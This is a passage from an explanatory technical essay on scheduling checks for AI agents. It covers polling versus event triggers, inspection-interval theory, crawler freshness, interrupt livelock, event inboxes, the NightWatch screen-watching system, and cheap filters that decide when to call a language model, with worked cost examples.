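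Some events are worth nothing unless the agent catches them in time. Suppose a batch of tickets goes on sale about once a month, sells out in ten minutes and is worth $50 to the agent's owner. A check at a random time has a 1 in 4,320 chance of catching the sale, so it gains about one cent on average but costs ten cents. Polling therefore loses money at any interval, and the owner needs either the date of the sale or some signal that it has begun.

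### Checking more often as trouble approaches

A check often reveals how close a problem is, even when there is nothing to do yet. An agent can wait much longer before rechecking a disk that is 60% full than one that is 95% full.

In *Learning Monitoring Strategies to Compensate for Model Uncertainty*, Hansen and Cohen (1993) worked out the best waits between checks for a small example. A process has five states, numbered 0 to 4. Left alone, it eventually reaches state 4 and stays there, with a penalty of 2 at every step. Restarting it from state 4 carries a penalty of 3 and returns it to state 0, while a restart in any other state has no effect. Each check carries a penalty of 1. Penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a penalty one step later counts for 95% as much.

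Standard methods for such problems assume that the agent sees the state at every step. The best policy is then to restart whenever the process reaches state 4. If the process starts in state 0, the restarts cost 1.06, but checking at every step forever adds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20, for a total cost of 21.06.

Hansen and Cohen let the agent choose both an action and how many steps to wait before checking again. For a wait of *m* steps, they use the one-step transition probabilities to calculate the probability of each state at the next check, and add up the expected losses until then. Dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, then finds the best action and wait for every state. The search stays short if the expected result improves steadily as the wait approaches the best length and worsens steadily beyond it, which they consider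 a reasonable assumption.

| State at the check | Best action | Steps until next check | Expected cost | Cost if checking every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 11 | 4.98 | 21.06 |
| 1 | Nothing | 8 | 5.70 | 21.28 |
| 2 | Nothing | 5 | 6.90 | 21.77 |
| 3 | Nothing | 2 | 8.44 | 22.64 |
| 4 | Restart | 11 | 7.98 | 24.06 |

Finding the process in state 3 is worse than finding it in state 4. In state 4 the agent pays 3 and has a fresh process. In state 3 the agent can't do anything useful yet, so it has to wait for the breakdown and pay for more checks to detect it.

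Most of the fall from 21.06 to 4.98 comes from checking less often, rather than from varying the wait. The published figures are enough to show this. Restarts cost 3 each and 1.06 in total when observation is free, so the agent makes the discounted equivalent of about 0.35 restarts. If it checked every five steps regardless of the state, the checks would cost 4.42. It would notice each breakdown at most four steps late, which adds no more than 0.35 × 4 × 2 = 2.8. With the 1.06 for restarts, the total is at most about 8.3, so checking every five steps achieves at least 79% of the saving.

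Research on inspecting equipment gives a similar picture. When a machine wears out, its failure rate *h*(*t*) rises with age, and the best intervals shrink. Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treated checks as so frequent that a smooth density could describe them. The resulting interval at age *t* is approximately

√(2*c*/(*d* × *h*(*t*))),

which is the square-root rule with the current failure rate in place of the average one.

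*Inspection Policies* gives the example of a machine whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age and whose average life is 443 hours. An inspection costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. The best schedule is to inspect the machine after 206 hours, then after further gaps of 102, 85 and 75 hours. Keller's approximation gives a first inspection at 178 hours, then gaps of 105, 88 and 78. By the chapter's cost formula, the best fixed interval, about 94 hours, costs roughly 11% more than the best schedule.

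In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) examined how closely a schedule has to match the optimum. They compared the best schedule for a machine with an average life of 200 hours with three simpler ones. One of these times inspections so that the chance of a failure since the last inspection is always the same. All three simpler schedules came within half a percent of the lowest possible cost, and Kaio and Osaki recommended using whichever was easiest to compute.

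People who plan inspections of bridges and other structures have reached much the same conclusion. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single components in which inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the probability of failure reached a fixed threshold, worked about as well as following schedules that took far more computation to produce.

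A fixed interval works less well when the danger varies greatly. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) considers a machine with three parts, where an inspection costs $5, a replacement $10 and each unit of downtime $80. The best interval is 3.3 time units when all the parts are new and very short when all are close to failing. With a single interval, the owner will either waste inspections on new parts or miss the failure of old ones.

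The best schedule also changes when checks can miss failures. Kaio and Osaki studied a machine with a constant failure rate and inspections that miss 10% of failures. In one of their examples, the best plan waits 15.1 time units before the first inspection and 13.4 before each later one. The later waits are slightly shorter because the owner knows the machine works at the start, but after a clean inspection there is still a small chance that it has failed.

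### Waiting a fraction of the time that remains

An agent often knows roughly when something will happen, such as when a long computation will finish. Cohen and colleagues describe a 1985 study by the psychologists Ceci and Bronfenbrenner in which children aged 10 and 14 faced this problem. They had to take cupcakes out of an oven at a set time while playing Pac-Man, and the only clock was on the wall behind them. They looked at the clock several times at the start, apparently to calibrate their sense of time, then rarely, and then often as the deadline approached.

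*Genetic Programming to Learn an Agent's Monitoring Strategy* (Atkin and Cohen, 1993) describes a strategy that produces the later part of this pattern. The agent estimates how much time or distance remains, covers a fixed fraction of it, checks, and repeats with the new estimate. Atkin and Cohen called this proportional reduction and later interval reduction. It suits cases where the error in the estimate is proportional to what remains, because the risk of overshooting is then the same at every check.

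In their example, a robot is 32 units from its goal. If it checks every five units, it makes six checks. If it checks at the start and then each time it has covered half the remaining distance, it also makes six, after 0, 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31 units. If the distance doubles, checking every five units requires about twice as many checks, while checking at each halfway point requires only one more.

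The same method would suit an agent waiting for a job that should take four hours. It would check after two hours, three hours, three and a half, and so on. The checks would become endlessly more frequent as the deadline approached unless there was a minimum gap between wake-ups. With a 15-minute minimum, the agent makes five checks by the four-hour mark, compared with 16 on a 15-minute timer.

Atkin and Cohen tested whether the strategy would emerge on its own by evolving programs for a simulated robot that had to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. The robot's sonar was less accurate at longer distances, and each use took energy. They started with 800 random programs of 30 commands each, then kept and recombined the best ones over hundreds of generations. They did this in 15 conditions with different distances and amounts of noise.

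Of the 15 winning programs, 13 used the sonar, and 12 of those used some form of interval reduction. This is weaker evidence for interval reduction than it appears, because several of the winning programs could check only once and so had no interval to reduce. The fraction of the distance covered between checks tended to fall as the sonar became noisier, from 0.7 to about 0.4, but only a few programs had a clear fraction to compare. Periodic checking also evolved in several noisy conditions and did slightly worse.

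In *Monitoring in Embedded Agents*, Atkin and Cohen (1995) report that interval reduction outperforms periodic checking on a wide class of "cupcake problems", both mathematically and in experiments. In *Monitoring Strategies for Embedded Agents* (1995), they report finding only a few general strategies, mainly these two, and speculate that there are no others.

Interval reduction is only an approximation in most cases. Cohen and colleagues point out that the best waiting time follows a gentle curve instead of a straight line, and that sometimes the agent shouldn't check at all because the deadline is too near or too far away. The right fraction to use depends on how much computation a check takes and the harm from missing the deadline, and they had no formula for it. Even so, Atkin found in experiments within the same project that interval reduction was a very good approximation.

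Lengthening the waits can also be right, as in Cloudflare's video example. If most videos finish quickly and the rest take hours, a video that has already taken a long time is less likely to finish in the next minute. In Keller's formula, *h*(*t*) is then falling, so the intervals should grow. An agent that shortened its waits would use most of its checks on the few slow videos.

### Dividing checks among many sources

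An assistant may have to watch an inbox, a calendar and a dozen websites with a fixed number of checks. Search engines face the same problem on a huge scale, because they keep copies of web pages that change without notice. An early study, Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, tested ways of scheduling repeat visits to web pages, using data collected from 270 websites over more than four months.

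When web pages change at random, visiting them all equally often always keeps more of the stored copies up to date than visiting each in proportion to its rate of change, according to lecture slides from Duke University. Neither method is optimal. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) notes that the optimal policy may ignore the fastest-changing pages completely.

A small calculation shows why. If a page changes λ times a day and the crawler, the program that fetches pages, visits it *f* times a day at equal intervals, its copy is current for a share of the time equal to

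(*f*/λ)(1 − e^(−λ/*f*)).

Suppose page A changes once a day, page B changes 20 times a day, and the crawler can make two visits a day. If it divides the visits in proportion to how often each page changes, its copies are current about 10% of the time on average. If it visits each page once, the average is 34%. If it visits A twice and never visits B, the average is 39%, the best possible. A copy of B stays current for only 72 minutes on average before the page changes again.

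This result depends on what the owner wants. A crawler needs the latest version of a page and loses nothing by missing the 19 versions before it. If B is a queue of customer complaints and each one needs an answer, ignoring it is the worst option. When the harm comes from the delay in handling each event, the best division gives each source checks in proportion to √(*rd*). A queue that receives 20 times as many equally urgent complaints as another should therefore get about 4.5 times as many checks. So before setting an agent to watch something that changes constantly, its owner has to decide whether each change needs a response or only the latest state matters.

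When to check also depends on when the agent will use the result. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) aims to have a fresh copy of a page when someone requests it, so a visit is useful only if it comes after a change and before the next request. Similarly, an agent that prepares a briefing for 7 a.m. gains little from checking the news at 2 a.m.

### Gradual drift and unreliable readings

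Some quantities change a little all the time, so there is no single event for the agent to find. Models of costly attention in economics deal with people in this position, such as a saver who must take the trouble to look up the value of an investment. In a simple version, the value follows a random walk whose variance grows by σ² a day, and acting on an outdated figure costs *k* times the square of the error each day. Between looks the squared error averages σ²*T*/2. The cost per day is then *c*/*T* + *k*σ²*T*/2, and the best interval is

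*T* = √(2*c*/(*k*σ²)).

This is the square-root rule again, with *k*σ² in place of *rd*. If typical daily movements double in size, the best interval halves. An agent that manages a budget or watches a price could apply this directly, since it can estimate σ from past movements.

When observing a system uses resources, an agent can also act without checking whether the system has changed. *Near-Optimal Design for Fault-Tolerant Systems with Homogeneous Components under Incomplete Information* (2020) models a computer system whose processors fail at random. At each step, the operator can carry on, pay to count the faulty processors, or pay to repair them without counting. In an example with fixed prices, inspection and repair both become more attractive when the last observation found more faults or was made longer ago. If the agent has waited long enough, it may do better to repair immediately,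 just as a high enough chance of a fault justified rolling back a deployment without reading the logs.

The square-root rule assumes that a single check is conclusive, but one slow response from a website may mean nothing. Statisticians often handle this with a Cusum chart, which adds up successive deviations from normal and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Box and Luceno (1998) showed that sampling more often while raising the limit can cut false alarms considerably without changing the rate of valid ones. Their result doesn't account for the computation each sample takes, which an agent would have to weigh against the false alarms it avoids. Still, noisy readings can justify checking more often than the rate of events alone would.

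### Learning how often events happen

All of these rules need a rate, which a new agent usually has to estimate from its own checks. Those checks may reveal only part of what happened. An inbox is an easy case because it keeps every message with its arrival time, but a web page or a price shows only its present state. In *Learning to Crawl* (2019), each visit to a page reveals only whether the page has changed since the last visit. As *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) explains, the crawler can't tell when the page changed or how many times.

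Counting the visits that find a change therefore underestimates the rate. Suppose a page changes 12 times a day on average and an agent checks it every four hours. About 86% of its six daily checks find a change, so it counts only 5.2 changes a day. If changes come at random, the chance of seeing none in an interval *T* is e^(−*rT*), and the agent can correct its estimate by using

*r* = −ln(share of checks that find no change) ÷ *T*.

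About 14% of the checks find no change, which gives the correct rate of 12 changes a day. The correction fails if every check finds a change, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. A common remedy adds one half to both the number of checks that found no change and the total number of checks. After 20 checks that all found changes, this gives an estimate of 3.7 changes per interval. That figure mostly reflects the added halves, and the agent can learn the true rate only by checking more often for a while.

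An agent that uses uncorrected counts can get into a loop in which it underestimates the rate, lengthens the interval, misses more changes and underestimates the rate further. The interval eventually settles. If the best interval would contain one change on average, the agent's interval ends up about 35% too long, which increases its total loss by less than 5%. If the best interval would contain two changes, the agent waits about twice as long as it should and its total loss is 26% higher. The error grows quickly as the number of changes per interval rises, so the correction matters most when checks take a lot of computation and changes are frequent.

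Learning also uses up some checks, which serve mainly to improve the estimate. *Learning to Crawl* analyses an "explore-and-commit" method, in which the crawler visits pages for a trial period, estimates their rates of change and then keeps to the schedule that would be best if the estimates were correct. The paper measures the method's regret, which is its total loss compared with a crawler given the true rates from the start. Regret grows in proportion to the square root of the running time, so running the crawler four times as long doubles the total regret but halves the average regret per day.

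That guarantee depends on the rates staying constant. Email slows down at night and picks up before a deadline, and an agent that stopped exploring in a quiet week would go on checking too rarely in a busy one. Its next check would at least reveal the extra messages, but checks for rare events provide little such evidence. After a month of checks that found no server failure, an agent can't distinguish a server that fails once a year from one that fails once in ten years, even though the best checking intervals for the two differ by a factor of about three.

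An owner in this position can use the minimax schedule Keller derived for when the probability of failure is unknown. This is the schedule with the lowest worst-case expected cost. It protects against a bad estimate, but will usually cost more than a schedule based on a good one.

People don't solve this problem perfectly either. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 30 volunteers decided how often to check for an event and could improve with experience. On average they did worse than 30 runs of a program that learned the rate statistically. The researchers then programmed two of the strategies the volunteers said they had used. These programs did better than the volunteers but worse than the optimum, so the volunteers may have done worse partly because they didn't follow their own strategies.

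## Waking when something changes instead of by the clock

An agent that polls makes many checks that find nothing, however well its owner chooses the interval. An event trigger avoids most of these checks by using a watcher that needs far less computation than the model. The watcher measures a quantity, such as how full a disk is, and a rule compares each measurement with a threshold, such as 90%. The model doesn't run until a measurement crosses the threshold and the harness wakes the agent to work out what to do.

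For decades, engineers have built machines that act when something changes instead of by the clock. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room gets too cold, and a satellite fires its thrusters when it has turned too far from the right direction. The theory of such systems, called event-triggered control, gives exact results for how much better a trigger performs than a clock.

### The triggering condition

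A controller that doesn't look continuously has to act on its last reading while the true state moves on. Write *x*(*t*) for how far the system is from its target and *x*(*tᵢ*) for the last reading. The controller's error is then *e*(*t*) = *x*(*tᵢ*) − *x*(*t*). Chu, Huang and Sun (2020), in *Event triggering control for dynamical systems with designable minimum inter-event time*, trace the standard condition to a 2007 paper by Paulo Tabuada. In its simplest form, the controller takes a new reading when

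|*e*(*t*)| ≥ σ|*x*(*t*)|,

where σ is a small positive number. Suppose σ is 0.2 and a room was 10 degrees too cold at the last reading. The next reading comes when the room is about 8.3 degrees too cold, because the error of 1.7 degrees is then a fifth of the remaining shortfall. Far from the target a rough idea of the state is good enough, and the controller needs more accuracy as it gets closer. If the control rule can tolerate moderately wrong readings, the system still settles at its target.

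When random disturbances keep pushing the system around, a fixed threshold is more common. The controller acts whenever |*x*| reaches some limit *d*.

### How much a trigger gains

Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, calculated the gain for a quantity that wanders at random. Its variance grows by 1 per unit of time, and the controller tries to keep it near zero. One controller corrects it every *h* units of time. The other resets it to zero whenever it reaches *d* or −*d*, which happens every *d*² units of time on average. For a fair comparison, the paper sets *d*² = *h* so that both controllers make the same number of corrections in the long run.

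The event-based controller leaves a variance of *h*/6, while the periodic one leaves (3 + √3)*h*/6, about 4.7 times as much. But the two also correct differently. The periodic controller applies a steady force until its next reading, while the event-based one gives an instantaneous push. If both give instantaneous pushes, the periodic controller's variance falls to *h*/2, and the ratio falls to 3.

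The threefold gain therefore comes from timing. A clock triggers some corrections when the quantity is already near zero and leaves some large deviations uncorrected until the next tick. The result assumes continuous, error-free measurement that uses no resources, and corrections that take effect at once. Åström and Bernhardsson found a larger gain for unstable systems, where deviations grow on their own, especially when corrections are far apart.

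The same arithmetic applies to the drifting price or budget in the last section. Suppose the figure typically moves by $10 in a day. An agent that updates its records once a day has a typical error of about $7.10. If it instead updates whenever the figure has moved $10 from the recorded value, it still updates once a day on average, but its typical error is about $4.10. To match that on a fixed schedule, it would have to check three times a day.

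The saving is smaller when wake-ups and errors are counted together. With a trigger, the best average interval between wake-ups is √3 times as long as the best polling interval, and the combined loss from wake-ups and errors falls to 1/√3, or 58%, of its level under polling. The watcher is therefore worth running only if it adds back less than the 42% saved. A script that reads a number from a disk easily meets this condition, but a language model that reads every incoming message may not.

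A single trigger has less advantage over a clock when it monitors many quantities. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) compares the best possible trigger with a clock for *n* randomly wandering quantities, using squared-error penalties and the best controller for each. For one quantity, the ratio of the clock's penalty to the trigger's is again 3. For more than one, it lies between 1 + 2/*n* and 3, and is lowest when all the quantities matter equally and vary equally. With ten quantities, it can be as low as 1.2, because the combined deviation of ten independent quantities grows at a fairly steady pace and a clock therefore does almost as well as a trigger.

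### Calculating the next wake-up in advance

When nothing can monitor a value continuously, a self-triggered controller uses each reading to calculate the earliest time the value could cross the threshold, and sleeps until then. Suppose a disk is 60% full, the threshold is 90%, and nothing on the machine can fill more than 5% of the disk in an hour. The agent can safely sleep for 30 ÷ 5 = 6 hours.

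The disadvantage is that the agent has to plan for the fastest possible change. If the disk actually fills at 1% an hour, it is 66% full at the next check, and the following wait is 4.8 hours. The disk covers a fifth of the remaining distance during each wait, so the agent follows the interval-reduction strategy from the last section. It wakes eight times in the first 25 hours, whereas an event trigger would not have woken it.

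A quantity that wanders at random has no fastest possible change, but the agent can choose a risk that it is willing to take. If the quantity is a distance *D* from the threshold and has a typical daily movement of σ, the chance of crossing the threshold during a wait of *T* days is 5% when

*T* = (*D*/(1.96σ))².

With typical movements of $10 a day, an agent $20 from the threshold can wait about 25 hours, and one $10 away can wait about six, because halving the distance cuts the wait to a quarter. Claude Code's loop is also self-triggering, since the model picks a delay after each run, but it uses no such formula, and nothing guarantees that the delay is short enough.

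### Triggers that fire without end

This formula gives waits that approach zero as the distance to the threshold shrinks. Event triggers can fail in the same way. If the first interval between triggers is an hour and each later interval is half as long as the one before, the trigger fires infinitely many times within two hours. Control engineers call this Zeno triggering, after Zeno's paradoxes, which divide a finite journey into infinitely many steps.

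Under Tabuada's condition, wake-ups can come closer and closer together because the permitted error shrinks as the system nears its target. He proved that the time between them stays above some fixed minimum if the system starts within a bounded region and its equations are sufficiently smooth. However, Chu and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Borgers and Heemels that arbitrarily small disturbances can remove this guarantee under some popular triggering rules.

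Real computers don't wake an agent infinitely often, but they commonly wake it many times for the same problem. If the agent wakes when a disk passes 90% full and usage hovers around that level, every temporary file may push it over the threshold and wake the agent again. One remedy is to rearm the trigger only after usage has fallen to, say, 85%.

The general fix is to set a minimum gap between wake-ups. *Sporadic event-based control of first-order linear stochastic systems* treats such a gap as necessary in any real implementation, and finds that triggers with one can still outperform periodic control. The harness should keep any event that arrives during the gap and test it when the gap ends, so that the response is briefly delayed rather than missed.

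A gap that is too long can make a system unstable, because the controller goes on acting on a reading that is badly out of date. Chu and colleagues designed a trigger that avoids this. At each wake-up it starts a countdown from a chosen value *Z̄*, and the countdown runs faster when the error is large compared with the state. The next wake-up comes when it reaches zero. For a linear system that a controller can stabilise, the shortest possible gap is

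(1/√(*b*ε)) × [arctan(√(*b*/ε)(1 + *Z̄*)) − arctan(√(*b*/ε))].

The designer chooses *Z̄* and ε, while *b* depends on the system and its controller. Raising *Z̄* or lowering ε lengthens the gap, but the gap always stays below 1/*b*, a limit set by how quickly old readings become dangerous.

A simpler design tests the trigger only at clock ticks, so the gap can never be shorter than one tick. Åström and Bernhardsson note that modern digital versions of event-based control generally work this way, sampling quickly but acting only when a reading passes the limit. They found that little is lost if the time between ticks is much shorter than the average time between triggers.

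This hybrid suits language-model agents because the test can cost far less than a call to the model. A script that reads the disk every minute runs 1,440 times a day for almost nothing. Calling the model that often, at the earlier price of just under two cents a check, would cost about $26 a day. The hybrid detects a change within a minute but can miss one that reverses between checks.

### Where a clock does as well or better

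The gains so far came from a watcher that sees everything relevant to the decision. Groups of agents often have no such watcher. *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that try to stay in agreement while independent random disturbances push them apart. Each agent sees only its own drift. When one has drifted by a set amount since the last reset, it sends a message and the whole group returns to agreement at once.

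They proved that above a certain number of agents, resetting the group at regular intervals keeps it in closer agreement than the triggers do, for the same average number of resets. In their simulations, the crossover fell between 30 and 55 agents, and the triggers did better below it. The proof assumes simple agents that drift like the wandering quantity above, share one threshold, and exchange messages that arrive instantly and never get lost. Changing that threshold doesn't move the crossover.

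The proof also suggests why the triggers lose. In a large group, the agent that has drifted furthest sets off each reset, and its drift gives almost no information about the others. For the other agents, the resets effectively come at random times. Random intervals lead to larger errors than equal intervals with the same average, because the error added in the long intervals exceeds the error saved in the short ones. Thelander Andrén and colleagues found that a trigger always beats a clock for wandering quantities, but their trigger used information about all the quantities together. Meister and colleagues also suspect that the triggers lose because they lack a global view, though they leave the exact cause open.

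Lost messages are another reason to wake by the clock. Meister and colleagues cite work on separate control loops sharing a network, in which event-triggered control did worse than periodic control once the network lost more than a certain share of messages.

A different limit applies in the worst case. Antunes and Hespanha (2023), in *Event-triggered control cannot improve the ℓ2 gain of h∞ optimal periodic control*, considered a sensor that sends readings to a distant controller. They measured performance by the ℓ2 gain, which is the largest ratio any disturbance can produce between its total effect on the system and its total size, both measured by summing squares. Suppose the best controller that receives a reading every *h* steps has a gain of γ. They proved that no combination of trigger and controller can guarantee, for every disturbance, both a gain below γ and an average of less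 than one reading every *h* steps.

The theorem covers linear systems that move in discrete steps, and it needs several assumptions:

- The controller can steer every part of the system, the measured output reflects every part, and control effort carries a penalty.
- The trigger sends a reading after some maximum number of steps even if nothing has happened. This maximum can be as large as the designer likes.
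- The trigger and the disturbance depend only on the states since the last message. The controller knows only the last reading it received and how long ago it was sent.
- Sending every *h* + 1 steps instead of every *h* makes the best achievable ratio strictly worse.
- A sufficiently small change in a certain worst-case disturbance never causes a trigger that would have stayed silent for *h* steps to fire within them.

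The proof constructs a disturbance using the trigger's rule. At each message, the construction checks whether the trigger will fire again within *h* steps. If so, the sensor is sending at least as often as the clock would. If not, the disturbance adds a small push that no message reports to the controller in time, and the effects of these pushes accumulate until the guarantee fails.

A trigger can still perform better and send less against ordinary disturbances. The theorem matters most for an agent facing someone who knows its threshold. A thief who learns that an agent wakes only for payments above $1,000 can make several of $900. An owner who expects such opponents has reason to keep some periodic checks of the total, which would find these payments.

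### When events arrive too fast

When triggers wake an agent, its workload depends on how often outside events occur, which makes the workload harder to predict and occasionally overwhelming. Operating system designers faced this problem with interrupts, signals that make a processor pause its current work to deal with a device. When a network card receives a packet, an interrupt lets the processor respond immediately without repeatedly checking the card.

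In *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, Mogul and Ramakrishnan describe a system where interrupts take priority over all other tasks. Under heavy traffic, the processor spends its time accepting packets and has no time left to process them. The queue of accepted packets fills up, and the processor discards new arrivals after working on them. In the extreme case, the processor is completely busy and delivers nothing, which Mogul and Ramakrishnan call receive livelock.

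The same thing can happen to an agent. Suppose it takes one minute to read each new request and four minutes to deal with one, and always reads new requests first. It can handle 12 requests an hour. If 30 arrive in an hour, reading them takes half the hour, and the agent finishes only seven or eight. If 60 arrive, it finishes none.

The remedy, according to MIT CSAIL's *Frequently Asked Questions for Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-Driven Kernel*, is to turn interrupts off under heavy load and poll instead. Polling wastes little when there is nearly always something to find. But according to lecture notes by Lyons, a system that takes every waiting packet at each poll still ends up in livelock, because it keeps putting new work ahead of old. Limiting the number of packets per poll, to five in the example given, solves the problem.

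Linux still combines the two approaches. According to *NAPI*, in the Linux kernel documentation, a device normally signals new packets with an interrupt, and the system then schedules a routine to process them. The system can also poll the device without waiting for an interrupt. An agent would do the equivalent by waking for single events when few arrive and taking limited batches from a list when many do.

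### An inbox for events and an occasional sweep

The durable event inbox that Anthropic recommends separates recording an event from acting on it. Ten emails that arrive during one run can therefore wait safely for the agent to handle together in the next run, which uses less computation than waking it ten times.

Anthropic also advises tracking each event's status so that the harness can find the ones that still need attention. The harness should mark an event as finished only after the run has done its work. That way, if a run crashes halfway, its event is still in the inbox and another run can take over.

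This safeguard creates duplicates. An agent may send a reply and crash before the harness records it, so the next run may send the reply again. Many outside services also resend an event when they get no confirmation that it arrived. Giving each event a unique identifier lets the inbox discard the second copy, but the identifier doesn't show whether an interrupted run already sent the reply. The agent should check for that before repeating anything that matters.

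The inbox can't hold events that the watcher never noticed. A watcher may break because the login it uses to read a calendar expires, or because a website changes its layout and the rule no longer matches. This is particularly dangerous because a broken watcher reports nothing, as a working one does when nothing has changed. An agent that also checks the sources directly at occasional set times catches the missed events and finds out that the watcher needs repair.

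Sweeps can be much less frequent than ordinary polling. In the earlier example of two important emails a day, the best polling interval was 2.2 hours. If a trigger catches 95% of those emails, the sweeps have to find only one every ten days. The best interval is then √20 times as long under the square-root rule, or about 9.8 hours. The daily cost of sweeps and late responses to missed emails falls from $2.19 to $0.49. This estimate assumes that the trigger misses emails independently. If it tends to fail completely for days at a time, the owner should sweep more often.

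### Waking on changes to the screen

A November 2026 design applies these ideas to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. These agents usually take a screenshot, reason about it, act, and then pause for a fixed time. The pauses last only seconds and fall within a single task, but they can still be too short, so that the next page is still loading, or so long that they waste time. The screen can also change while the model is reasoning, so that the agent clicks where something used to be.

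*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) replaces the fixed pause with a system called NightWatch, which captures the screen ten times a second and uses a simple pixel comparison to detect significant changes. A small model with 0.8 billion parameters then outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of questions about the screen, such as whether a dialog box has appeared or a page is still loading. Ordinary code compares each probability with a threshold.

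The code interrupts the large model's reasoning if the probability of a new dialog, error or page reaches 0.5. It cancels a planned click if the probability that the target has gone or changed reaches 0.8. After an action, it wakes the large model once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds and the small model gives a probability of at least 0.99 that the screen has settled. On test examples from the training tasks, the code recognised 183 of 196 settled screens with this 0.99 threshold and woke the large model too early in 1 of 201 cases.

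NightWatch also uses timers. It examines a static screen once a second in case the pixel check has missed a change, and it ends every wait after ten seconds at most. It allows at most two interruptions and two cancelled actions per step, so a flickering screen can't block the agent indefinitely.

Su and colleagues tested it on 100 desktop tasks from a benchmark called OSWorld-Verified and 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, where web pages change as the agent works. They ran each task three times. These are the results with the larger of two models:

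| | Fixed pauses | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Time per desktop task, excluding model calls | 197.4 s | 132.7 s |
| Total time per desktop task | 666.0 s | 614.7 s |
| Desktop actions based on an outdated screen | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Cost of model calls per desktop task | 2.10 cents | 2.16 cents |
| Changing web tasks completed | 39.5% | 44.2% |

Waiting time fell by a third, the clearest gain, but total time fell by only 8% because the large model's reasoning takes up most of each task. The cost of model calls barely changed, and the small model needs its own graphics processor, so the design saves time but not computation.

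The evidence that NightWatch helps agents complete more tasks is weak. The difference on desktop tasks is well within the variation between runs. On the web tasks, the smaller of the two models completed 34.7% with or without NightWatch. The larger model completed 39.5% with the original fixed pauses, but 33.3% when the researchers rebuilt the fixed pause in their own software. That difference is bigger than the one between NightWatch and the original fixed pauses.

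Triggers based only on pixel changes gained much less. On the web tasks, such rules completed 30.6%, slightly fewer than the rebuilt fixed pause. On the desktop tasks, waking the model whenever the pixels stopped moving left it waiting 179.8 seconds per task, compared with 113.1 seconds for NightWatch in a matched run. A page often stops moving briefly while it loads, and the small model had learned from recordings to tell such a pause from a finished page.

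NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the large model can reason. In the fastest games, every screenshot is out of date by the time the model has chosen where to click, and interrupting it only makes it start again.

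## Checking in stages, from a cheap filter to long reasoning

NightWatch checks a screen in stages, and checks that are minutes or hours apart can have stages too. A filter that uses much less compute than the language model runs often and decides whether to call the model. When the filter fires, the harness makes a short call to the model, which handles the easy cases. The model reasons at length only if the short call identifies a hard case.

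In an email assistant, the filter could be a script that checks the sender and subject of each new message. In the short call, the model reads the message and then archives it, answers it or alerts the owner. Long reasoning might follow if a client proposes three meeting times and all of them clash with the owner's other commitments.

### What a filter saves

Suppose a filter costs $0.0001 each time it runs and a model call costs $0.10. Something that matters has happened at 2% of the clock's ticks. The filter passes 95% of those ticks to the model, along with 5% of the rest. Over 1,000 ticks, the model reads 19 of the 20 that matter and 49 of the 980 that don't, so it runs 68 times instead of 1,000. The average cost per tick falls from $0.10 to

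0.0001 + 0.068 × 0.10 = $0.0069.

For every 1,000 ticks, the filter saves about $93 ($0.0931 per tick) but misses one event. It is therefore worth using unless a missed event costs more than about $93. Finding the missed event by having the model read all 932 rejected ticks would also cost about $93.

Most filters produce a score, and the owner chooses how high it must be before the filter fires. Say a lower threshold would catch 99% of the events but also pass 20% of the other ticks. If the model recognises every event it reads, the options compare like this:

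| Per 1,000 ticks | Strict filter | Lenient filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 68 | 216 | 1,000 |
| Cost of checking | $6.90 | $21.68 | $100 |
| Events missed | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Best choice if a missed event costs | Under $18 | $18 to $392 | Over $392 |

An owner who loses $50 by missing an event should lower the threshold, even though the strict filter would still be better than none.

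How much harm a miss does depends partly on whether the filter gets another chance. A filter that measures how full a disk is will measure it again at the next tick, so a random error only delays the response, whereas a filter that checks each email only once can't correct a miss. Errors may also follow a pattern that doesn't show in the 95% average. For example, a script that looks for the word "urgent" will miss every urgent message from someone who never uses the word.

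To find out what a filter misses, the harness can send a random 1% of the rejected ticks to the model. In the example, this increases the computation used for checking by about 14% and uncovers one missed event per 100,000 ticks, or about every ten weeks at one tick a minute. An owner will therefore learn quickly how often a filter raises false alarms, but will need much longer to learn how often it misses events.

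### A small model that decides when to call a large one

Liu and colleagues built a filter for assistants that watch a user's desktop and offer help. It represents the user's activity as a graph that connects each event to the files, programs and websites involved and to the events around it. The graph links two edits to the same script through that script, whereas a language model reading a written log has to work out that both lines refer to the same file.

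A small neural network uses this graph to calculate the probability that the user would want help now and to score files and other items for relevance. If the probability reaches 0.5, the harness calls a language model with the recent history and up to 20 of the relevant items. The network has 1.16 million trainable parameters and relies on a fixed text encoder with another 109 million. It takes 11.13 milliseconds per event on a server and 13.99 on a laptop. On the same server, two small language models that only had to answer yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds, and the fastest call that produced a full suggestion took about 1,500 milliseconds.

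They compared nine kinds of trigger using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that needed help scores higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The graph model reached 0.738, so it ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. The best language-model trigger reached 0.668.

That comparison used small Qwen3 language models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that a graph model ranks events better than a leading language model would. One of them wrote a suggestion first, and the harness counted any non-empty suggestion as a decision to help. This method took almost four seconds per event and ranked events no better than chance.

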